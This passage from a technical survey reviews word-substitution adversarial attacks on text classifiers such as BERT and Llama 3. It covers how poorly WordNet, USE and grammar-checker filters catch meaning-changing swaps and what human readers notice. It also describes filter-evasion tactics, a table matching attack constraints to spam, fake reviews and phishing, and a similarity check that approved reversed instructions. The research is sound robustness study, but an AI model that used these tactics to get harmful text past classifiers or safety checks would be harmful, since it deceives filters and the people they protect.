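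The automatic tool must have picked some wrong senses, and WordNet often splits a word into senses so close that a synonym of one also works for another. The true share of bad swaps may therefore be somewhat below three-quarters, but given examples like these, it is unlikely to be small.

Other attacks don't use WordNet, so Chiang and Lee checked those attacks' candidate words against it. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, they collected 30 candidates from three sources. The table shows how many of the 30 fell into each category on average.

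| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

When BERT fills in a missing word, its candidates include nearly as many antonyms as synonyms with the right sense, and very few of either. For "Private" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", its candidates included "google", "chapter", "ukrainian" and "baltimore". The counter-fitted vectors produced "Confidential", "Undercover" and "Soldier", which are at least related to some meaning of "private".

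WordNet is a strict standard, however. For "Sets" in the same headline, one of BERT's suggestions was "announces". "Team Announces Launch Date" means much the same thing, but WordNet doesn't list "announce" as a synonym of "set". Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they had no human judges look at the last column.

About 9% of TextFooler's swaps in news stories were words that WordNet lists as synonyms, in any sense, or as other forms of the same word. In human ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues, readers accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps when they saw them in context. Even if readers accepted every swap that WordNet lists, another 15% of swaps must have been acceptable to them but missing from WordNet. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different texts.

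WordNet's antonym lists also miss swaps that reverse an opinion. They identify only 21 antonyms among the nearly 132,000 swaps that TextFooler made in successful attacks on IMDB reviews. But TextFooler has replaced "dullest" with "neatest" and "beautifully" with "terribly", and neither pair is listed as antonyms.

### What the filters can separate

A filter could still make up for an attack's poor candidates if good swaps score higher than bad ones. For word vectors, Chiang and Lee compared synonyms that match the original word's sense with one kind of bad swap at a time. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a random one.

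| Right-sense synonyms against | Score of the word-vector filter |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter can hardly recognise a wrong sense, because a word has the same vector in every sentence. Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, which also supplied some of the antonym pairs that counter-fitting pushes apart. The near-perfect score for antonyms therefore shows that counter-fitting worked on listed opposites, but not that the vectors can detect unlisted ones.

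TFAdjusted, with its strict thresholds, often makes swaps like "film" to "films" because other forms of the same word score below 0.5. In attacks on news stories, these made up 5% of TextFooler's swaps and 43% of TFAdjusted's. The share of synonyms with the right sense rose only from 0.8% with TextFooler to 4.3% with TFAdjusted.

To test the sentence filter, Chiang and Lee took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and made new versions by replacing one to ten of the words TextFooler had replaced. Each version used only one type of replacement, such as antonyms or right-sense synonyms. They then used USE to measure similarity over 15-word windows, as TextFooler does.

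The average score for antonyms stayed close to the average for synonyms no matter how many words were changed, and wrong-sense synonyms scored the same as right-sense ones. Even replacing words with random common ones kept the similarity above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Comparing whole stories instead of windows raised all the scores, as the averaging model predicts.

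### Why two papers disagree about USE

Morris concludes that USE works as a constraint, while Chiang and Lee conclude that it can't filter bad swaps. Most of the disagreement comes from the number of words changed. Chiang and Lee compared synonyms and antonyms at equal numbers of swaps. Morris required his antonym attack to change at least three words, but let his synonym attack stop as soon as the label changed. In the averaging model, one unrelated swap in a 20-word review gives a similarity of 0.95, and three give 0.85. USE could therefore get a respectable ACCS from the number of changed words alone, regardless of their meaning.

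Morris prints two altered versions of a film review that illustrate the problem. The synonym attack changed two words and scored 0.96 for similarity. The antonym attack changed three, turning "it may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" into "it may displease those who hate movies..." and "young" fans into "old" ones, and scored 0.92. The synonyms lowered the similarity score by an average of 0.02 each, so three would have lowered it to about 0.94. The extra word therefore accounts for about half of the gap between the two scores.

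An appendix to *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* contains a fairer test. Morris took 1,000 sentences from SNLI and replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in each, once with synonyms and once with antonyms. He reports the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen synonym version scores higher than a randomly chosen antonym version. Guessing would give 0.5. USE scored 0.635 and BERTScore 0.710, which reverses their ranking in the main experiment. BERTScore also did better on PAWS (0.662 to 0.608), a collection in which many sentence pairs share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and USE at detecting larger ones. When the number of swaps is equal, USE is only a little better than chance at telling synonyms from antonyms, which agrees fairly well with Chiang and Lee's data.

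ACCS has two further weaknesses. Like PWWS, Morris's synonym attack takes words from WordNet without checking their sense, so some of the successes he counts as first-order must be wrong-sense swaps. The score also depends on the victim classifier. On SNLI, the same USE model scored 0.730 with BERT as the classifier and 0.678 with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

Chiang and Lee's results have a different limit, because their audit shows that USE misses changes of meaning but not how often those changes turn a classifier's supposed errors into correct answers. They tested USE only on news topics, where a change of meaning often leaves the correct label the same, so an antonym that gets past the filter may still expose a real error by the classifier.

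### What each grammar check catches

Attacks check grammar with part-of-speech taggers, language models or hand-written rules. The table shows how each kind of check is likely to treat four replacements for "recommend" in the sentence "Most critics recommend the film", based on how the check works.

| Replacement | Part-of-speech tagger | Language model (GPT-2) | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
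| recommendation | Rejects, unless nouns and verbs may be exchanged | Probably rejects | Reject if a rule covers it |
| recommends | Accepts if all verb forms share a tag | Probably rejects | Reject if a rule covers it |
| urge | Accepts | Probably accepts | Accept |
| condemn | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |

The broad part-of-speech categories in TextAttack put "recommend" and "recommends" together, just as they do "know" and "knew".

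A language model can detect more errors, since "Most critics recommends" is rare in ordinary text. But GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, so the probability it gives a substituted word doesn't reflect clashes with later words. "Most critics urge" begins many normal sentences, such as "Most critics urge caution", and the problem appears only when "the film" follows. Similarly, changing "film" to "films" in "The new film was slow" can go undetected because the clash comes at the next word, "was".

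The cut-off also affects which words pass. Morris's limit allows a word to be about seven times less likely than the original. In the earlier invented example, "The acting was ___", "horrific" was between five and six times less likely than "terrible", so it would pass, while "Tuesday" would fail by a wide margin. "Fantastic" was more likely than "terrible", so no limit of this kind could remove it.

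Hand-written rules catch only the errors that their writers thought of. Chiang and Lee measured how many verb errors LanguageTool, the rule-based grammar checker in TFAdjusted, misses. They took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. "IBM to hire even more new workers" became "IBM to hires even more new workers", and "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" became "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". LanguageTool flagged an average of 0.97 errors per text, about 22% of those introduced. It flagged none in the three altered texts shown in the paper.

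This helps explain how one of TFAdjusted's successful attacks turned "turmoil in world oil market" into "turmoil in world oil marketed". The earlier counts of errors in TextFooler's texts also came from LanguageTool, so they are probably too low.

### Newer sentence encoders

USE dates from 2018, so a better encoder might fix the sentence filter. Chiang and Lee repeated their test with four other encoders. One of them, all-mpnet-base-v2, was then the top-rated model in a popular library of sentence encoders, but it was no more usable as a filter than USE. Two small models did separate antonyms from synonyms better on average. Both were fine-tuned only on STS-B, sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. One of the two, which the A2T attack uses as its filter, now carries a warning that it produces low-quality embeddings. An encoder's general ranking is evidently a poor guide to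 how well it separates antonyms from synonyms.

Text encoders can also give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the more recent encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave a sentence and its paraphrase 0.82, though people had rated the pair 0.96, and gave the same sentence and its negation 0.94. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders in general still give high scores to pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) tests encoders with five kinds of rule-based edit, including antonym swaps, and calls an inserted "not" the most challenging.

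Comparisons like the one with gte-base-en-v1.5 are unfair in one respect, because a negation keeps nearly all the words of the original while a paraphrase usually replaces many of them. The negation would therefore score higher even with an encoder that gave some weight to meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured this difference in wording with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across the two. Reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06.

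When Frias compared reversals with rewrites of this kind, the AUC was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning every rewrite scored below every reversal. He then built a balanced set with close and distant wordings of both kinds of text. On that set, the same nine encoder set-ups had AUCs from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.815. When both the reversals and the paraphrases stayed close to the original wording, the best two encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90.

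This last comparison is the relevant one for word-substitution attacks, because replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym leaves the same overlap. The best recent encoders therefore look more promising as filters than USE, which scored 0.635 in Morris's appendix. But the evidence is thin. Frias had only ten pairs of each type per task and one annotator, the texts were short hypotheses and instructions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

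An encoder that ranks texts well still needs a threshold, but the best threshold for a given encoder moved by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on how much wording the two texts shared. The averaging formula has a similar problem with text length, since replacing one word with an unrelated one gives a score of 0.80 in a 5-word text and 0.98 in a 50-word text.

Frias also tested a check from a working AI system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It compared the two versions with an encoder and flagged pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One of them, scoring 0.9608, turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug.

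A model trained for natural language inference might do better, since contradiction is one of its labels. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail et al., 2025) uses one to build test sentences for encoders. It alters a sentence by rule, for instance by adding a negation or inserting a WordNet antonym, and keeps the result only if the model classifies it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people each checked 200 of the surviving pairs and found a change of meaning in at least 98% of them.

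But in Frias's test, an inference model had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of instructions and only 0.53 on another set written separately. The two findings are compatible because Li, Michail and colleagues started with edits designed to change the meaning and could discard every doubtful case, while a filter has to classify every candidate the attack generates.

Another remedy is to train encoders on negations and antonyms. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* does this with examples written by a large language model. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* uses the same five editing rules in training and testing. A good score there would show that the encoder had learned those rules, but this may not help with "dullest" and "neatest". The word vectors' score of 0.980 on antonyms has the same limit.

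### The filters in recent attacks

Recent attack papers still rely on the older tools. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tries to find the most influential words with fewer queries to the classifier. Its main attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms, trying the most similar first. The paper describes no check of a word's sense, although Chiang and Lee's first recommendation for WordNet attacks was to choose the right sense. To show that the altered texts stay close in meaning to the originals, it reports similarity scores from all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders Chiang and Lee found unsuitable as a filter.

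Those scores are close to what the averaging model predicts for unrelated words. If an attack replaces a share p of the words with unrelated ones, the model gives a similarity of 1 − p. The figures below use the standard method of choosing words, which tests each word in turn.

| Victim classifier and dataset | Words changed | Averaging model, unrelated words | Reported similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
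| Llama 3, IMDB | 7% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 12% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 11% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| T5, Yelp | 20% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

This suggests that the reported similarity mostly reflects how many words the attack changed, which the paper reports separately. It doesn't prove that the replacements were unrelated to the originals, because all-mpnet-base-v2 doesn't simply average word vectors. The attack succeeded on 98% of the IMDB reviews it tried against Llama 3, but without a better test of meaning we can't tell how many of those successes were errors by Llama 3.

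*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes the 50 nearest neighbours of a word in a counter-fitted space and chooses the one that keeps the sentence vector closest to the original. The paper describes no minimum for word or sentence similarity, so the attack can use a bad substitute if all 50 candidates are bad.

They check the quality of their results with USE and LanguageTool. On Yelp reviews, their attack changed 1.0% of the words and had an average USE similarity of 0.995. A typical Yelp review in their data has 133 words, so the attack changed one or two of them, and the averaging model would give about 0.99 for any replacements. The five other attacks in the comparison changed between 2.0% and 3.4% of the words and still scored 0.993 or 0.994. On texts of this length, USE scores barely differ between the six attacks, and they don't show that any of the attacks kept the meaning.

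A weak filter is especially risky for PivotAttack because it looks for and replaces a small group of words that keep the classifier's label the same however the rest of the text changes. In the review "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", it picks "hard" and "resist". Liang and colleagues present this as a strength, since changing these words "destroys the positive sentiment". But if the sentiment is gone for readers as well, the classifier is right to change its label. Liang and colleagues asked ten computer science students which words looked important in such reviews, but not whether the altered reviews still meant the same thing.

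## What readers notice in attacked reviews

Encoders and grammar checkers miss so many bad swaps that asking readers is the only reliable way to learn how an attack affects them. Attack papers have usually relied on very few people, such as two judges per task for TextFooler and three for BERT-Attack. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people about nine attacks. Readers thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked reviews, but gave about 72% of the attacked reviews their original label.

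### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. They used nine attacks: TextFooler; BERT-Attack; BAE; CLARE; PWWS; FGA, the faster version of the genetic attack; IGA, another genetic attack; PSO, which looks for words that share basic units of meaning; and an early greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues.

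They recruited 200 of the 378 participants through the survey site Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn and university networks. Of the full group, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency. The instructions explained that a program might have replaced some words, but gave no hint about how it chose the new ones. The questionnaire had three parts.

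- **Attacked and unaltered reviews, mixed.** Each person read five of each, on different subjects. For each review they chose positive or negative, said whether it respected the rules of grammar, rated how clear its meaning was from 1 to 4, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the words they suspected.
- **Attacked reviews with the number of changes given.** Each person read four more attacked reviews and marked exactly as many words as the attack had changed.
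- **Attacked reviews beside their originals.** For the same four reviews, each person said whether the attack had added grammatical errors and rated from 1 to 4 how well it had kept the meaning.

The survey deliberately covered edits ranging from light changes to 40% of the words, so it includes more heavy edits than an attack normally makes. About half of the TextFooler answers in the first part are about reviews with more than 30% of their words changed. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on Yelp, it changed about 16% of the words.

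### The label survives more often than the meaning

Readers gave the dataset's original label to 71.86% of attacked reviews and 88.78% of unaltered ones. They disagreed with the dataset on about 28% of attacked reviews, but they would have disagreed on about 11% without any attack, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers judged it computer-altered | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
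|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
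| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | |

Readers labeled reviews altered by the first five attacks in the table significantly less accurately than unaltered reviews. The other four attacks showed no significant difference, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. TextFooler's 85.9% comes from 192 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be from 81% to 91%.

Readers scored close to the 50% that guessing would give on reviews attacked by BAE and CLARE. But they found these reviews at least as clear as the average attacked review and less suspicious than most, so it seems unlikely that they were just guessing. More likely, many of the reviews clearly expressed the opposite opinion, since both attacks can replace a word with its antonym. In an example from *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), BAE changed "bad" to "great" in "resembles a bad high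 school production of grease". The new version is fluent, but it turns an insult into something like a compliment.

The genetic attack changed the same phrase to "recalling a naughty high school production of lubrication". "Lubrication" replaced "grease", which referred to the musical *Grease*, so the comparison no longer makes sense, but hardly anyone would take the sentence as praise.

TextFooler often changes a review's meaning but not its sentiment. Readers nearly always gave its altered reviews the original label, but they rated how well it kept the meaning at only 2.47, about midway between "somehow" and "almost". Its counter-fitted vectors exclude most listed antonyms, so a replacement for a negative word is usually at least vaguely negative. Reviewers also tend to express their opinion several times. When TextFooler changed "hampered by its predictable plot" to "restrained by its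 predictable conspiring", it removed the complaint about the plot, but "restrained" and "predictable" still sound negative. That is enough for a reader to choose between positive and negative, so many of TextFooler's successes on sentiment expose classifier errors.

### What gives a swap away

Tonni and colleagues print several reviews that TextFooler altered, taken from the earlier study by Morris and colleagues, with the votes of the ten judges who decided whether each was real or altered. The swaps in the table come from three of those reviews.

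| What sounds wrong | Original | TextFooler's version | Judges who suspected the original | Judges who suspected TextFooler's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense of the word | "predictable plot" | "predictable conspiring" | 1 | 7 |
| Words that don't go together | "paper thin" | "paper lean" | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong register | "often fabulous" | "frequently mega" | 2 | 6 |
| Broken agreement | "a wide supply of" | "a wholesale affords of" | 2 | 6 |
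| Broken construction | "so enamored" ... "that" | "even enamored" ... "that" | 1 | 5 |

The judges voted on whole sentences, each with several swaps, so their votes don't show which swap they noticed. "Lean" can replace "thin" in many sentences, but the fixed phrase is "paper thin", not "paper lean", and a dictionary of synonyms doesn't record this. "Mega" is a real word of praise, but it is casual and clashes with the rest of a review that mentions "noteworthy characters". The broken construction is harder for a program to find, because "even enamored" is fine until "that" follows it.

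### Suspicion, clarity and grammar

In the survey, readers thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews, but they also suspected 21.4% of the unaltered ones. With equal numbers of each, they were right about 69% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler alone. An attack would look as natural as unaltered text if readers suspected about 21% of its reviews, but they suspected 46.5% even for FGA, the least suspected of the nine attacks.

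Both numbers are probably higher than they would be in everyday reading. The participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts, while people who read film reviews for pleasure aren't looking for replaced words.

When readers suspected an attacked review, they marked 45.3% of the altered words. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so someone who marked every word would have scored 100%. The second part of the survey is a better test because readers had to mark a set number of words. They found 52.4% of the altered words, while picking at random would have found about a quarter. The rate ranged from 39.4% for CLARE to 65.9% for the Kuleshov attack.

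Readers were more likely to suspect attacked reviews that they found less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the attacked reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "almost clear" and 25.5% of those rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for unaltered reviews. Clear writing may make a text look human, but readers who already suspect a text may also judge it less clear, so the link doesn't prove that improving clarity would remove suspicion.

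The grammar results that Dyrmishi and colleagues report may be backwards. They report that readers saw errors in 38.9% of attacked reviews, and that readers suspected 44.6% of the reviews with errors and 73.0% of those without. They conclude that grammar doesn't explain suspicion. But the survey question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the text had no errors. If somebody later read those answers as "yes, it has errors", then readers in fact suspected 73.0% of ungrammatical reviews and 44.6% of grammatical ones.

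A mistake that reversed the answers to the first question would also explain two other oddities in the paper. When readers saw the attacked reviews alone, the rate of errors was highest for CLARE (53.8%) and lowest for BERT-Attack (23.7%). When they also saw the originals, the rate of added errors was lowest for CLARE (16.4%) and highest for BERT-Attack (55.4%). Readers also seemed to report fewer errors as the attacks changed more words, although LanguageTool found more. The paper doesn't confirm such a mistake, but its claim that grammar is irrelevant can't be relied on until someone checks the published answers.

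The comparison with originals avoids this problem because readers judged directly whether the attack had introduced errors. They said it had in 40.6% of cases. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the attacked reviews, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that it misses many.

### More changes and more fluent readers

Reviews with more changed words looked more suspicious, were less clear and kept less of their meaning. This partly explains why FGA did so well, because FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, while the other attacks could change up to 40%.

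The number of changes had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label. A single antonym can reverse a short review that might keep its overall tone after a dozen substitutions of vague synonyms. Attacks also stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, so the reviews with the most changes may be those that originally had the strongest sentiment.

Fluency in English made little difference to the label either. Readers with limited, professional and native proficiency gave the original label to 72.4%, 72.6% and 70.7% of attacked reviews. Native speakers were the most likely to say that an attack had added grammatical errors (45.0%, compared with 31.7% of readers with limited proficiency). But readers with professional proficiency suspected the most attacked reviews (64.6%, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for the limited group). The paper presents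 this as better detection, but doesn't report how often each group suspected unaltered reviews, so the professional group may just have been more inclined to suspect any review.

### When people choose the words

An experiment by Mozes and colleagues, in which 43 people tried to fool RoBERTa by replacing words in film reviews, suggests that programs' poor word choices are only part of the problem. If they were the whole problem, people should do much better than programs.

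The crowd workers first wrote their own texts to fool the classifier and succeeded 80% of the time. They then replaced words in existing reviews without any rules and succeeded 86% of the time. When they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, their success rate fell to 48.8%. Researchers with experience in language processing fooled the classifier even less often.

People's failed attempts kept the sentiment much better than their successful ones, and the same was true of the automatic attacks that failed often enough to compare.

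| Who chose the words | Sentiment kept when the classifier changed its label | Sentiment kept when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |

This is to be expected if the classifier is often right, because choosing swaps by their effect on a good classifier favours swaps that change the sentiment. The participants' easiest way to move the classifier's confidence was probably to break the rule against changing the meaning. Only one of TextFooler's attempts failed, so its failed and successful attempts can't be usefully compared.

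One participant made RoBERTa classify a scathing review as positive by changing "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest". Readers rated the altered review 4.3 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original, and still considered it very negative. But among all successful attacks that kept the sentiment, Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between human swaps and those of any automatic attack.

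People were far more efficient, though. They needed an average of 10.9 queries for each of these successes, while TextFooler needed 515 and the PSO attack about 141,000. (The count for people leaves out the queries that the interface used to highlight important words.)

BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successes in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, but 55.4% of the time in the larger survey. The reviews in the experiment had no 50-word limit, and BAE changed only about 4% of the words in the successes that kept the sentiment, so readers had much more of the original text to judge from. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings per review and excluded reviews with an exactly neutral average, while the survey counted each person's positive or negative answer separately.

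### The same swap in a different sentence

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier that resists word swaps on its test reviews would also resist them on similar sentences. Their method first changes a few words in a review, with no requirement to keep the meaning, until it finds a version in which one synonym swap changes the predicted label. (They call this a second-order attack, but it has nothing to do with fooling a similarity model, which is what *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* means by the term.)

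In one example, the method changed "a sometimes tedious film" to "a sometimes disturbing film". Replacing "sometimes" with "occasionally" did not change the classifier's label for the original, but it changed the prediction for the altered version from 62% negative to 55% positive.

Zhang and colleagues had three people rate the sentiment of sentences from 100 successful attacks, before and after the synonym swap. The ratings matched the reviews' original sentiment in 85% of cases before the swap, but only 71% after it.

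Both figures are for the same word pairs, so bad synonyms can't explain the 14-point gap, and the sentences themselves must matter. The search selects sentences whose classification is easy to change, and people may be unsure about those too, since "disturbing" can be praise or criticism depending on the film. The scoring also counts two neutral ratings as a disagreement, so 29% is an upper limit on how often readers thought the swap had changed the sentiment.

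Some swaps in the attacked reviews would bother a careful reader. The synonym list gave "quarry" for "career" in a sentence about a filmmaker, and "juvenile" for "young" in one about women. People rated how likely each text was to be an unaltered original, on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged only 3.87, and the changed versions 3.63.

### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical wherever people read the altered text. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's goals, which researchers have disagreed about for years.

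The influential survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that a practical attack must be imperceptible and correct in grammar and meaning, because readers or grammar software would catch obvious errors. It allows such errors only when the examples are meant for training a more robust model.

Gilmer and colleagues had already looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and had found no compelling case. A subtler change can help an attacker deny responsibility or continue for longer, but an attacker who can't make one will usually settle for something more obvious. A spammer doesn't even need an original message to alter, because any email that gets past the filter and delivers the advertisement will do.

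Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply this argument to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They compare two ways of getting a vulgar joke about a toaster past a filter. PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and lost the joke. A real user put a space in the middle of the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. Anyone would notice these changes, but they left the vulgarity intact. For attacks on security systems, Chen and colleagues prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries over keeping the changes small and the writing good.

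They also reverse the 2019 survey's view of training data. They argue that training examples should be well written and close to the originals because poor ones may harm the model, whereas clumsy ones are often good enough for an attacker. The weaker results that Morris and colleagues got from training on TextFooler's output are at least consistent with this.

Some attackers have to fool a person as well as a program. Besides phishing emails, Tonni and colleagues give the example of fake reviews, which readers will dismiss if they look computer-generated. Fake news has the same problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an attack that got a false story past a detector by adding names such as "Donald Hobo", which would make the story hard for readers to believe.

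The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and only object to putting fluency ahead of the attacker's main goals. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise say that the right criteria depend on the use. Both agree that a harmful message has to keep its meaning, which many word-substitution attacks fail to do. Obvious tampering can also fail without a human reader noticing it, because a spelling corrector may be able to undo it before the text reaches the classifier.

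The following table applies these arguments to the four kinds of constraint.

| Purpose | Semantics | Grammaticality | Overlap with an original | Non-suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a classifier's errors | Keep the reader's label | Only for claims about well-written text | Not needed | Not needed |
| Making training examples | Keep the reader's label | Needed | Useful | Not needed |
| Posting abuse past a filter | Keep the abuse | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
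| Sending spam | Deliver the advertisement | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful |
| Posting fake reviews | Express the intended opinion | As good as in real reviews | Not needed | Needed |
| Phishing or spreading fake news | Deliver the false message | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

Fake reviews are the closest match to what the 378-reader survey tested. An attacked review must express the right opinion and pass as human writing. Readers suspected 60.3% of the attacked reviews, so at most 39.7% can have done both, and the figure would be about 29% if the two outcomes were independent. Someone posting thousands of reviews might accept a success rate that low, but someone sending a single targeted phishing email probably would not.

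## Tests in which the sentiment word is meant to be reversed

Changing "terrible" to "fantastic" in a review is a bad attack because it changes the correct label, but it can be a good test if the expected label changes too. A classifier that labels "This movie had terrible acting" negative should label "This movie had fantastic acting" positive, and it fails the test if it labels both negative.

Chen and colleagues call a text that exposes this fault an obstinate example, and Tramèr and colleagues call it an invariance-based adversarial example. In symbols, F(x′) = F(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x′). TextFooler can't find such examples because it searches only for texts that change the model's predicted label.

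Somebody still has to supply the new correct label, O(x′). The simplest way is to have people write the changed texts.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews. They told the workers to revise each review so that the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The new reviews are called counterfactual because they show what the reviewer might have written if they had held the opposite opinion.

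The researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review, earning $0.65 per edit for about five minutes' work. The researchers checked every edit, rejected about 2%, and dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable edit. They split the remaining 2,440 pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

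*SALAD* (2025), a paper on training with such data, prints the review "Long, boring, blasphemous. Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." A person reversed its sentiment by changing "boring" to "fascinating", "blasphemous" to "soulful" and "glad" to "sad". "Glad" is normally a positive word, but here it is part of the complaint, so a program that only replaced negative words would have missed it. The paper also prints a machine-written version, in which the writer hates the movie and is tired of watching it, so the sentiment is still negative.

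Many of the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected don't use antonyms. One worker put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and another raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers editing the same review often changed different places, overlapping on only about a quarter of the positions that either of them edited.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on ordinary reviews and tested them on both versions of the test reviews.

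| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| LSTM | 1,707 | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The support vector machine, which here gives each word a weight and ignores word order, did no better than guessing on the reversed reviews. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint. Editors had no reason to change those words, so they still pointed to the old label in a reversed review. When the researchers deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, the classifier trained on the remaining text still got 57.8% of the original test reviews right.

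Adding the reversed reviews to the training data weakens these associations, because "horror" then appears in both versions of a review. With 3,400 training reviews, half of them reversed, BERT scored 88.5% on original reviews and 95.1% on reversed ones. When trained on the same number of original reviews, it scored 90.2% and 86.1%. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a program to generate looser rewrites, which in some settings were better training data than the minimal human edits.

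Kaushik and colleagues also had workers rewrite sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT, trained on 500,000 pairs, scored 90.4% on the originals but 54.3% on pairs in which workers had changed only the premise.

The clearest case of the fault is an LSTM that was given only the statement, without the premise. It still scored 69.0% on the originals, because the wording of SNLI statements often indicates the label. Kaushik and colleagues then paired each statement with two new premises, one for each of the other two labels. The LSTM's input hadn't changed, so its predictions stayed the same. A prediction that had been right was now wrong for both premises, and one that had been wrong was now right for one of the two. Its accuracy should therefore have been (100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5%, and they measured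 15.4%.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that experts, ideally the people who built the dataset, write these tests. The experts make small edits to a test item that usually change its correct label but leave its other quirks in place. The resulting group of texts is called a contrast set. The experts don't look at a model's answers while editing, because doing so would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

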